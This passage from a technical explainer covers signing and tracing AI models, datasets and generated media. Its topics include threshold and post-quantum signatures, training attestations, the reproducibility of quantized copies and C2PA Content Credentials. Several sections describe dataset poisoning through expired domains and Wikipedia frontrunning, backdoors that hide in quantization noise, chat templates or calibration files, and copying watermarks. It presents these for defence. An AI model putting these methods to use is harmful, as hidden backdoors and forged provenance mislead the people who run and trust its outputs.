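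In TALUS, the holders do most of the work in advance. They prepare masks and discard those whose *w* lies too close to a rounding boundary, so they need only one round of messages once they know what they are signing. This suits a service that signs answers all day better than a developer with four releases a year. As with FROST, the holders have to protect the prepared values and never use one twice.

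NIST has not yet compared the three for speed or security. The Mithril and TALUS teams have also told it that patents may apply.

Our developer doesn't have to wait for them, because a t-of-n check works with ordinary ML-DSA signatures. Three signatures at ML-DSA's middle strength take 3,309 bytes each, or about 10 kilobytes in total. The holders can also use different algorithms, under the same rule as for device makers, so that no algorithm protects more than *t* − 1 of the keys. With two holders on ECDSA, two on ML-DSA and one on SLH-DSA, an attacker who completely breaks any one algorithm is still at least one key short, though after breaking ECDSA or ML-DSA, coercing one other holder would be enough.

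### Splitting a hash-based key

Hash-based signatures avoid lattices. In the simplest kind, the signer picks two random secrets for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hashes of all the secrets. To sign, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit is 0 or 1.

This is easy to split. A dealer shares each secret with Shamir's method, and three holders release their shares of the chosen secrets. The holders have no masks to hide, and no signing attempt fails.

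But each key can safely sign only one message. Suppose the key for a two-bit hash has secrets *a*₀, *a*₁, *b*₀ and *b*₁. Signing 01 reveals *a*₀ and *b*₁. Signing 10 with the same key reveals *a*₁ and *b*₀, so anyone can then sign 00 or 11 too. Practical schemes such as LMS collect many one-time keys under the root of a Merkle tree, and the signer has to keep track of which ones have been used.

The holders must jointly keep track of which keys they have used. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 sign the June release with key number 40. Holder 3 then restores her computer from a May backup and signs an urgent fix with holders 4 and 5. None of these three has a record of the June signing, so they may use key 40 again. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so a reliable record at every holder would prevent the reuse. The dealer could also give each of the ten possible trios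 its own block of keys. Trios would then not need to coordinate with each other, but a trio could still reuse its own keys after its members restore old backups.

SLH-DSA doesn't need a record of used keys, because the signer picks from so many that harmful reuse is extremely unlikely. But the signer derives all the keys' secrets by hashing one short seed, and holders can't hash their shares of the seed separately and combine the results. They would have to compute many hashes jointly while keeping the seed hidden. NIST's list includes two hash-based threshold proposals, Haystack and TALH.

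### NIST's call for threshold schemes

All these proposals answer the call that Brandão and Peralta published in January 2026. Teams first had to submit a short preview and give a talk. NIST received 60 previews in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24, and the third round's talks ended on 13 October. The previews cover encryption and other tools as well as signatures. One proposes a threshold version of HAWK, and its team submitted the write-up in September, two months after Anthropic's attack.

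Only teams that submitted a preview can submit a full package, which must contain a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. As of late November, NIST had not set the deadline for packages. After the deadline, the public will analyse the packages, and NIST will write a report that describes the schemes and may recommend further steps.

The call gathers reference material and will not by itself produce a standard, so a vendor that advertises "NIST threshold ML-DSA" in 2027 could mean only that somebody submitted the scheme. The call does set useful minimum conditions. Each team must prove its scheme secure against holders who actively cheat, and at least argue that it survives an attacker who chooses which holders to compromise as the attack proceeds.

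### Preparing signatures to outlast their algorithm

A dual signature consists of an old-style signature and a post-quantum one on the same manifest. Vought's memo requires a verifier to check both, so that a forger has to break both algorithms. If the software accepts either one, the forger needs to break only the weaker one.

The verifier's settings must therefore determine which algorithms are accepted. Trail of Bits gives the example of JWT, a common format for login tokens, in which each token specifies its own algorithm. Some software accepted tokens that specified "none", which anyone could forge. Sigstore now offers a fixed list of algorithms, and the organisation running the service chooses from it.

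Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, compares three ways to protect Sigstore's log and certificates:

| Design | What a quantum attacker could still forge | Size of the file beside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | Certificates and log entries | 6.5 KB |
| The log signs everything twice | Certificates, though the log would expose them | 16.9 KB |
| The log and the certificate authority both sign twice | Neither | 43.6 KB |
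| The certificate authority signs batches of certificates, and the log signs twice | Neither | 15.1 KB |

The batches save space because one large signature covers a whole Merkle tree of certificates, but every user would need new software. In all three designs the engineer's own signature on the manifest stays ECDSA. An attacker could compute her private key, but couldn't backdate a new signature in the protected log to the few minutes when her certificate was valid. Conner left the choice of design open in the talk.

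Old signatures need renewal. To renew one, somebody hashes the manifest, its signature, the certificate and the log proof together, then gets a timestamp on that hash from a service that uses a newer algorithm. This works only if it happens before anyone can forge the old signature, and the new timestamp will eventually need renewing too.

A log operator can renew every entry at once by getting a post-quantum timestamp on the log's latest Merkle root, since that root covers all earlier entries.

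The developer should also sign the old manifest again with its new key for people who download the model later. It must first check that its copy of the files still matches the old manifest, or it may vouch for a file that somebody has altered. It must also send users the new public key, signed with the old key, while they can still trust that signature.

### A model signed in 2025 and disputed in 2032

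Suppose our developer signed a model through Sigstore in June 2025, with manifest *M* and ECDSA on P-256. In January 2027 the developer got a post-quantum timestamp on the whole package. Suppose also that in 2030 researchers publish a practical way to compute P-256 private keys. In 2032 a hospital says the developer shipped it a backdoored version in 2025, and produces a different manifest, *M*′, with a valid signature in the developer's name. The developer says *M*′ is a forgery.

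| Evidence in 2032 | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| The P-256 signature on *M*′ | Almost nothing, since anyone could have made it after 2030 |
| A log timestamp on *M*′ signed with ECDSA on P-256 | Almost nothing, for the same reason |
| A new signature by the developer on *M* | Shows only what the developer says now |
| The timestamp of January 2027 | Shows that *M* and its signature existed by then |
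| A Merkle root that a university saved in 2025, with a proof for *M* | Shows that *M* was in the log in 2025, and depends only on hashes |

The last two rows establish that *M* is genuine, but the developer could have signed both manifests. To test that, an investigator has to check a full copy of the 2025 log against the university's root and search it for other entries under the developer's name. If *M*′ isn't there, either it is a forgery or the hospital accepted a model without checking the log.

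The hospital could also be telling the truth. The developer may have signed *M*′ in 2025 and now be using the broken algorithm as an excuse to deny it. Once anyone can forge a signer's signature, the signer can also deny real ones. The hospital can rebut the denial only if it got its own timestamp on *M*′ before the break, or if the log contains the entry. Customers therefore have as much reason as publishers to save and renew signatures.

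The hospital's lawyers may question the January 2027 timestamp as well, because it came a month after the NSA's warning. If the undisclosed findings concerned P-256, a well-funded attacker might already have been able to forge signatures by then, and only a few companies and agencies know since when. The university's copy from 2025 is harder to challenge. A developer that waited for the US signature deadline, the end of 2031, would have renewed its signature more than a year after everyone could forge it.

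## From training data to the copy people run

Even if our developer renews its signature for decades, that signature covers only the files listed in the manifest. The developer made those files from data that other people wrote, and many users will run a compressed copy that a stranger made. To trace such a copy back to the data, a user needs a signed record of every step, and a different party is best placed to sign each one.

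| Step | Who can sign | What the record ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a dataset | The dataset's publisher | A name and version to the hashes of the data |
| Our developer downloads it | The developer | A date to the data that actually arrived |
| The developer trains a model | The platform that runs the training | The hashes of the data, code and settings to the hash of the weights |
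| A volunteer compresses the model | The volunteer | The hash of the original weights, and every setting, to the hash of the copy |

### Signing a dataset

A dataset manifest works like a model's, but datasets are often bigger and change more often. Hashing a 10 TB dataset as one file would take more than eight hours at a third of a gigabyte per second, the slowest hashing rate that Gan and Ghodsi measured, and correcting a single record would mean rehashing the whole file. If the publisher splits the data into 1,000 pieces and arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree, a correction means rehashing one 10 GB piece, which takes about 30 seconds, and recomputing the ten hashes above it. Training software can also check each piece as it loads.

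When the data changes, the publisher signs a new manifest that includes the hash of the previous one. The versions then form a chain, and a training record can name exactly one of them. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partners in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that publishers sign the original data and that each person who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends post-quantum signatures and an append-only record of changes. If someone crops or resizes an image for lasting use, the new version should be a separate entry.

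Deleting data is harder to fit into this scheme. If a person demands that a publisher remove their medical record, the publisher can delete the piece containing it and keep that piece's hash. The old signature still verifies, but nobody can check what the piece contained anymore. A hash can also reveal a short record. For example, anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for matches in the manifest, unless the publisher mixes a secret random value into each hash.

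### Datasets that only list web addresses

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion web addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on it has to download the pictures separately. Publishing the pictures would take several hundred terabytes and could break copyright or privacy rules. A signature on the list doesn't protect the pictures, because whoever controls a website can change what its addresses return.

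Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. Website names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. For $60 the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, which earlier work had found to be enough for some attacks. For $1,000 an attacker could have bought at least 0.02% of the images in any of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. The attack is called split-view poisoning because the dataset's curator and a later downloader see different content. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

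The remedy is to store a hash *h*ᵢ = H(*x*ᵢ) of each image beside its address. The downloading software hashes each download and discards any that doesn't match. This stops the attack, but it also discards harmless images that a website has resized or saved in a new format. Carlini's team had the original images of Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, and downloaded them again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so enforcing the hashes would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes don't solve this, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same fingerprint as the original.

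Hashes do not prevent frontrunning, another attack described in the same paper. Some datasets are periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could vandalise each article shortly before it was copied. Editors would soon undo the damage on the site, but it would remain in the snapshot, and hashing or signing the snapshot would only protect the poisoned text from later changes. The researchers estimate that this could have affected 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if nobody had blocked the attacker's accounts. A curator can copy articles in random order, or hold the snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections before signing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day removes most of them.

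When Carlini's team began its work, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them. By the time the paper appeared, the publishers of six datasets had added SHA-256 hashes, and img2dataset, the most widely used downloader, had an option to check them. The NSA and its international partners have since issued guidance that describes both attacks and recommends hashes, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

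Carlini and colleagues also wanted publishers to enter their lists in a public log, so that a dishonest or hacked publisher couldn't give one customer a different list from everyone else. Witnesses protect software releases in the same way.

The NSA guidance tells users of outside data to sign a dataset when they take it in, so our developer doesn't have to wait for publishers to sign it. If the developer signs a manifest of every image it received, some of those images may still be poisoned, but once somebody discovers that a website changed hands in March, investigators can find which of its images went into the model.

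### Attestations of a training run

An attestation of a training run is a signed statement that links the hash of the weights to the hashes of everything that went into making them. Software companies already sign such statements for ordinary programs, often in a format called in-toto. Each in-toto statement contains a file's name and hash, called the subject, and a set of claims about that file. A typical example is on the download page for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a tool for comparing models. Its subject is the installation package, and its claims identify the code repository, the exact version of the code, the automated workflow that published the package and the entry in Sigstore's log.

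SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard a provenance record is to fake. Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose code it is building.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what such a statement should contain for a language model:

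| Part | What the statement records |
|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions and hashes of the datasets, and the rules for sampling from them |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and their exact version |
| Environment | Versions of the software libraries, and the hash of the system image |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and random seeds, among others, as hashes |
| Hardware | Type of processor and driver versions, as hashes |
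| Run | Start and end times, a checksum of the log, and the hashes of the output files |

The statement covers the data and the output together, so nobody can move its claims to another model. If the developer swaps the weights, the hash in the last row will no longer match them.

The value of the statement depends on who signs it. If an engineer fills it in by hand and signs it, users have to trust the engineer. A training platform can instead fill it in automatically and sign under its own identity. An engineer who wants to hide a dataset then has to compromise the platform, or have a script fetch the data over the network if the platform doesn't block or record that. If the developer owns the platform, users still have to trust the developer. A cloud company that hosts the training would make a better witness, because it and the developer would have to collude to falsify the statement.

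Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that checks these statements before a model enters a company's systems, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. They had planned tests but had no results yet. Since few publishers sign anything, a strict version would quarantine most of what a company downloads.

### Bills of materials

An attestation describes one event, while a software bill of materials lists every component of a product, so that a company can quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list for AI systems in May. The seven countries' cybersecurity agencies produced it with the European Commission.

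The list should include a hash of each model and the name of the hash algorithm, a description of the model that includes its lineage (for example, which model it was fine-tuned from), a hash of each dataset, where the data came from and how people collected, processed and labelled it, and the signature of the list's author. None of this is mandatory. The working group warns that such a list isn't enough unless companies connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the guidance to change as AI develops. The AI items add to the general ones for software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) announces the first new edition of those general items since 2021.

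These lists can be incomplete or misleading even when the signature is valid. The author of a list may not be the model's maker, so the signature may belong to a reseller who copied the details from a web page. An author who doesn't have the model file can enter its hash as "unknown". The G7 guidance also suggests hashing "the dataset file", which for a dataset like LAION contains only web addresses. A list can also truthfully include a dataset and a model without any evidence that the model was trained on that dataset. To provide that evidence, the list has to point to a training attestation.

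### Why nobody can simply repeat the training

An attestation for a large model usually can't be checked by training the model again from the listed inputs and comparing hashes, even with an unlimited budget. The equivalent check, rebuilding from the listed inputs and comparing hashes, works for much ordinary software.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits:

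- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

During training, thousands of processors add up their results in an order that varies from run to run, which causes tiny rounding differences. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so these differences affect everything that follows. Two honest runs therefore produce models that behave much alike but have completely different hashes. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and a different type of processor may still round differently. Anyone checking a model by repeating its training would also need as much computing power as the original run and all the data, which the developer may not be allowed to share.

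### Training in trusted hardware, or repeating a part of it

One alternative is to train inside a trusted execution environment and have the chip attest to the program and its inputs. *Atlas* (2025) describes a framework that backs the records of a machine-learning pipeline in this way. It leaves the coordination of several protected machines for future work, though large models are trained on many machines at once.

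The slowdown from confidential computing may be small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without it on one server with NVIDIA B200 processors. With protection on, a finished language model ran 1 to 3% slower when they configured the software well, and 30 to 40% slower with the stock settings. They trace the slowdown to a fixed delay each time the main processor starts an operation and to the encryption of traffic between graphics processors. The encryption probably slows training more, since the processors exchange results at every step. If these exchanges take up 20% of each step and encryption makes them take a quarter longer, training takes 5% longer.

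Trusted hardware protects least well against the owner of the machine, as the TEE.fail attack showed. When a developer trains on its own servers, that owner is also the party whose claims the user wants to check. The evidence is better if an independent company hosts the servers.

The other alternative is to repeat a random part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished weights, at regular intervals and signs their hashes as it goes. An auditor picks some intervals, reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. If there are *N* intervals, the developer cheated in *m* of them and the auditor reruns *k*, the chance of catching it is

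*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

With 10,000 intervals and 100 reruns, the audit takes about 1% of the original computing. It catches a developer that cheated in 100 intervals about 64% of the time, and one that cheated in a single interval 1% of the time. Storing 10,000 checkpoints of a 100 GB model also takes a petabyte. An honest rerun gives slightly different numbers, so the auditor has to allow a margin, and a careful cheat can hide small changes within it.

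*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a third approach, using zero-knowledge proofs to let a developer convince others that it fine-tuned a model correctly on data with a given hash, without revealing the data. The paper also warns that checking the training is "hollow without credible claims about the data". Even a perfect proof that a model came from a particular dataset is little use to someone who doesn't know what the dataset contains.

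### Compressed copies and how they differ

The next link, quantization, takes less time than training and is much easier to repeat, yet almost nobody can check it. Model weights usually come as 16-bit numbers. The copies people run on their own computers are mostly quantized to about four to eight bits per weight, so our developer's signature isn't valid for them.

Quantizing works on small blocks of weights. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the software stores the block 0.31, −0.12, 0.48, 0.07 as the whole numbers 3, −1, 5 and 1, and the user's computer multiplies them by the scale to get 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The software tries many scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference in the tenth digit can change which one the software keeps, and the stored numbers change too.

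Liu and Tsai treat the copy *Q* as the result of a procedure with five inputs:

- *W*, the full-precision weights
- *θ*, the recipe, which assigns a compression type to each tensor (one of the tables of numbers that make up the weights)
- *C*, a calibration file that records which weights matter most when the model runs on sample text
- *M*, everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and the chat template
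- *E*, the environment, meaning the version of the quantizing software, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic

They define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of copies that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit.

### None of 198

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models, that had the most downloads over 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights. The other 198 came from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai scored one file from each repository, preferring Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit type. To pass, a repository had to make the full-precision weights and any calibration file available, and record the quantizer's version and the environment.

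None of the 198 passed, and 148 of them lacked only the record of version and environment. GGUF has no field for this, so no publisher could have passed using the file's metadata alone. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each model. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program that did the quantizing. No card gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting.

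The zero measures what publishers write down. A checker can still guess the missing details and try each guess until the hashes match. Liu and Tsai tested this on two files from each of four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. They used the release named on the card, the publisher's calibration file and the software's standard recipe. Only one of the eight files matched.

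Two omitted settings explained most of the failures. One was the recipe, which the card gave only as "Q4_K_M" even though the publisher had compressed some tensors less than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does. A checker can copy the details from the header of the finished file.

The other was floating-point contraction. When a program computes *a*·*b* + *c*, some processors can do both operations in one step and round only at the end. With two significant digits, 1.3 · 1.3 − 1.6 gives 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1 in two steps and 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09 in one. By default, the compiler used different methods on the two types of processor in the study, x86 (most PCs and servers) and Arm.

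| Files | Card's details only | Recipe added, x86 | Recipe added and contraction off, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, Q8_0 (8-bit) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The x86 builds of the recent releases already had contraction off. The two extra failures on Arm come from blocks that contain only zeros, which the two processors store as different bytes with the same meaning. The 7B file that never matched came from an older release that compiles for the exact processor of the build machine, and only the publisher knows which machine that was.

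The result also held for IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. The same publisher's Q4_K_M copy matched in 263 of 363 tensors with the card's details and in all 363 with the recipe. With contraction off, four compression types came out identical on both processors, and the model's error at predicting text rose by 0.06%, which is within the noise. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

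The calibration file is a bigger obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the sample text the publisher had linked, and none of its 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but quantizing with the new file changed 141 of 335 tensors. This is a small version of the problem with repeating a training run, and the only solution is again for the publisher to supply the file and sign its hash.

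### Why the quantizer's signature isn't enough

The volunteer who made the copy could sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had inserted a backdoor. Our developer's signature covers *W* and the volunteer's covers *Q*, but neither proves that *Q* came from *W*.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer sign a record of all the inputs, with hashes of *W*, *C* and *M* and full details of *θ* and *E*. Anyone can then rerun the procedure and compare the result with *Q*. Most users won't do this, so independent rebuilders would do it for them and publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy if all honest rebuilds agree. A cautious company could set its software to accept a copy only when, for example, three of five named rebuilders have confirmed it, which is another use for a t-of-n signature check.

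The volunteer usually starts by converting the developer's files into a full-precision GGUF. The *W* in the record is the hash of that converted file, which the developer never signed, so rebuilders have to repeat the conversion too. Liu and Tsai did this for one model and got the same bytes.

Existing formats could record most of this. SLSA records have general fields for inputs and build settings. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, includes hashes of the original, the copy and the quantizing tool. But none of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file as an input or describes the environment well enough for an outsider to recreate it.

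Checking only a sample of the copy saves little. A 7B model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. By the formula for repeated training intervals, a checker has to rebuild several hundred thousand blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered ones, and still needs the 14 GB original.

### Attacks that rebuilding misses

Rebuilding shows that the volunteer followed the stated procedure, but an attacker who controls one of the inputs can still make the result harmful. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, described how to prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. An honest volunteer who quantized such weights would produce a harmful copy, and every rebuilder would get the same one. A dishonest volunteer can also choose a harmful calibration file or chat template. The signed record preserves evidence of whether the harm came from the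 original weights or from a file the volunteer chose, but somebody still has to inspect it.

If honest rebuilds differ because the environment is unknown, a checker can only judge whether the differences look like ordinary rounding. Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could hide in those differences. When the checker had to allow for several possible environments, about two million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or 0.2% of its 4-bit weights, could pass for harmless variation. A targeted attack needed far fewer edits. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. If the environment were recorded and honest rebuilds were identical, either attack would change the hash.

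### Comparing weights when nobody has signed

Most copies in circulation have no signed history, and some publishers lie about where their models came from. Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit in 2026 for such cases. It checks the weights for signs that models share an ancestor, so it works without a signature or the publisher's cooperation.

Fine-tuning changes most weights only a little, and models that different teams train from scratch have unrelated weights even if they share a design. A simple measure of this is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (|*a*|·|*b*|), where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares. Compare the weights (3, −1, 5, 1) with two others:

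- a fine-tuned version, (3, −1, 4, 1), gives 31 / (6 · 5.2) = 0.99
- an unrelated model, (−2, 4, 1, 5), gives 0

The kit combines a measure like this with four others. One compares the distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and another compares the embeddings' sizes. A third compares the small layers that keep values in range, and the fourth compares how the size of the weights varies with depth. The kit leaves the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often share one.

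In Cisco's test of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, the toolkit classified 96.4% correctly. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* also reports a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, or three missed related pairs and one false match. The toolkit found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy in the test. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

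The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 well-known ones. At a rate of one false match in 56, each search would produce two or three false matches. The true figure is probably lower, because the kit skips models of very different size and Cisco chose difficult pairs for its test. The estimate is also uncertain, since it rests on a single error.

The kit's first stage deserves more suspicion. It compares the models' configuration files and reports a "confirmed match" if the designs are close enough, but Cisco points out that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. A company about to accuse a rival of copying should look at the scores for the weights themselves. Cisco describes the results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof", and its list of difficult cases doesn't include weights that a copier has deliberately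 disguised.

Weight comparison also can't show whether a copy is safe. For example, a backdoor hidden in the chat template leaves the weights unchanged, so it wouldn't affect a score based on them. The method is better suited to questions about licences and ancestry. Cisco's example is Composer 2, a model that the code-editor company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese developer. A customer with rules about where its models come from would want to know that.

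A high score also doesn't show which of two models came first, so it can't settle a dispute in which our developer and a rival each accuse the other of copying. A dated entry in a transparency log would help, because whoever signed the weights earlier must have had them by that date.

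## Signed records attached to AI-generated media

Most people who see a model's images never handle its weights, so they can't use a signature on the weights to find out where an image in their news feed came from. With Content Credentials, the software that makes or edits an image puts a signed history inside the image file.

The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of its specification in January and had reached version 2.4 by July. The format also works for video, audio and PDFs. Version 2.3 added support for live broadcasts, which the broadcaster signs segment by segment, and for plain text, where the record is stored in invisible characters.

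### What the record contains

C2PA calls a record a manifest. Like a model's manifest, it is a signed list of hashes, but its entries are statements instead of files. The software does the following:

1. It writes assertions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Each is one statement about the image, such as which program created it and when. One assertion has to contain a hash of the picture, and another often contains a small copy of it.
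2. It writes a claim *C*, which lists every assertion with its hash H(*a*ᵢ).
3. It signs the claim, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*C*)).
4. It stores the assertions, the claim and σ in the file.

The record sits inside the file it describes, so it can't contain a hash of the whole file. The software reserves a space for the record, hashes everything outside that space, and then writes the record into it. The software may also leave other parts out of the hash, such as a photo's embedded caption, and anyone could then change the caption without invalidating the record. A viewer's software reports these extra omissions but doesn't treat them as a failure.

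The claim has two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". The signer vouches for the created assertions but only passes on the gathered ones, such as a description that a user typed in.

Viewers must reject a record that carries two signers' certificates, so a publisher can't require separate signatures from t of n signers. A FROST threshold signature would work, because FROST can produce a single Ed25519 signature, which the format accepts. If an image service signs thousands of pictures an hour, the share holders would have to be machines, because people couldn't approve each picture that quickly.

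### One image, from the generator to a reader

Suppose a travel magazine asks our developer's service for a picture of a lighthouse. A designer opens the picture in a photo editor, brightens the sky by hand and uses the editor's AI tool to remove a boat.

The developer's server writes the first record, which includes the time, the name of the software, the hash of the image and a statement that a model created the whole image. The server signs the record and gets a trusted timestamp on the signature.

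The photo editor has to check this record when it opens the file. It copies the developer's manifest into the new file unchanged and refers to it in an assertion called an ingredient, which contains the manifest's hash and the result of the check. Then it lists the designer's changes, hashes the edited picture and signs a new claim with its own key.

Since 2024, C2PA has treated hardware and software as the signers, so the second signature identifies the editing program rather than the designer using it.

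When a reader opens the picture in software that supports Content Credentials, the software

- finds the last manifest in the file, which describes the picture in its current form
- checks the timestamp, and whether the editor's certificate was valid at that time
- checks whether the certificate leads to an authority on its trust list
- checks the signature on the claim, and the hash of each assertion
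- checks that the developer's manifest still has the hash given in the ingredient
- hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the last manifest.

C2PA calls a record "trusted" if it passes every check, and only "valid" if the signer is missing from the trust list.

| What happened to the edited picture | What the reader's software finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A trusted record |
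| Someone changed one pixel | The picture doesn't match its hash |
| Someone altered the statement that a model made it | The statement doesn't match its hash in the claim |
| Someone wrote a new record and signed it with their own certificate | A valid record from a signer who isn't on the trust list |
| Someone moved the record to another picture | That picture doesn't match the hash |
| Someone took a screenshot | No record |

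The reader can't check the developer's hash, because it covers the picture as it was before the edit and that version is no longer in the file. The reader has to rely on the editor's signed statement that the original matched its record. A dishonest editing program could take a genuine record from a camera, attach it to an AI-generated picture and describe the change as light retouching. The small copy of the original in the first manifest gives some protection, because a reader who looked at it would see a different scene.

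Later editors may also remove assertions from earlier records, for example to protect a photographer who would be in danger if the location of a picture were known. The old claim still contains the hash of the missing assertion, so its signature still verifies, and the new record must list what the editor removed. Editors may not remove the list of changes or the hash of the picture, but they may drop an older manifest by removing the ingredient that points to it. The history then shows only that something was there. If the lost manifest contained the statement that a model made the picture, the editor can repeat it in the new record.

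Software can skip the online check for revoked certificates and still report a record as valid. This is how pictures from Nikon cameras with revoked certificates passed as valid.

A record without a timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Version 2.3 accepts no post-quantum signatures, and viewers ignore a timestamp that uses one. A publisher that wants to protect old pictures with a post-quantum timestamp must therefore store the timestamp outside the record.

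### Finding a lost record

The exact hash is the strongest link between a record and a picture, but it breaks easily. A website that shrinks a picture changes nearly all of its bytes and may also discard the record. C2PA therefore allows two looser links, watermarks and fingerprints, which can lead back to a copy of the record in a database called a manifest repository.

A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that encodes a short number. For example, a pattern might add 2 to the brightness of the first and fourth of four pixels and subtract 2 from the others, so a grey patch of (100, 100, 100, 100) becomes (102, 98, 98, 102). The detector adds the first and fourth values and subtracts the other two, which gives 8 for the marked patch and 0 for the original.

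An attacker can copy this mark without knowing the pattern. Smoothing the marked patch gives 100 everywhere, and subtracting that from the marked patch leaves (2, −2, −2, 2). The attacker adds this to a patch from another picture, (60, 60, 61, 61), and gets (62, 58, 59, 63). The detector computes 62 + 63 − 58 − 59, which is 8 again. Real watermarks cover far more pixels, and some depend on the picture's content, which makes copying harder.

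The repository then returns a genuine record with a valid signature, but for the wrong picture. The exact hash in that record won't match the picture, but it wouldn't match an honest copy that a website had shrunk either. Someone could use this to put a news agency's mark on a fake, or an AI generator's mark on a real photograph to discredit it.

Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. Software computes the fingerprint from what the picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar fingerprints. For instance, it might divide the picture into four areas and write 1 for each area brighter than average and 0 for the others. Areas with brightness 200, 90, 180 and 30 give 1010. After a website recompresses the picture, the values might be 197, 93, 178 and 33, which still give 1010, although the two files have unrelated SHA-256 hashes.

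Fingerprint matching can produce false matches. Suppose a fingerprint has 64 bits and two unrelated pictures agree on each bit half the time. If the software accepts up to 8 differing bits, a search among a billion pictures finds about 0.3 false matches on average. If it accepts up to 12, to recognise more heavily altered copies, it finds about 230. An attacker can also craft a picture to match, as Carlini's team pointed out for datasets.

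| Link | Survives shrinking or a screenshot? | How it fails | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No | Any change to the hashed bytes breaks it | The signer signed this picture |
| Watermark | Usually | An attacker removes it or copies it to another picture | This picture contains the mark that belongs to the record |
| Fingerprint | Usually | Unrelated pictures match by chance or by design | This picture looks like the one in the record |

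C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends using all three together. This helps against crude copying. If someone copies the watermark from a picture of a lighthouse into a picture of a riot, the fingerprint in the recovered record won't match the riot picture. It helps much less if the attacker has changed only a face or a street sign. The specification forbids software from using a watermark or fingerprint in place of the exact hash, so a recovered record can suggest a picture's history but can't confirm that this copy is unaltered.

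### Declaring that a model made it

The record includes whether a model made the picture. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to write this. The main signal is a field called digitalSourceType, whose values come from a list kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry.

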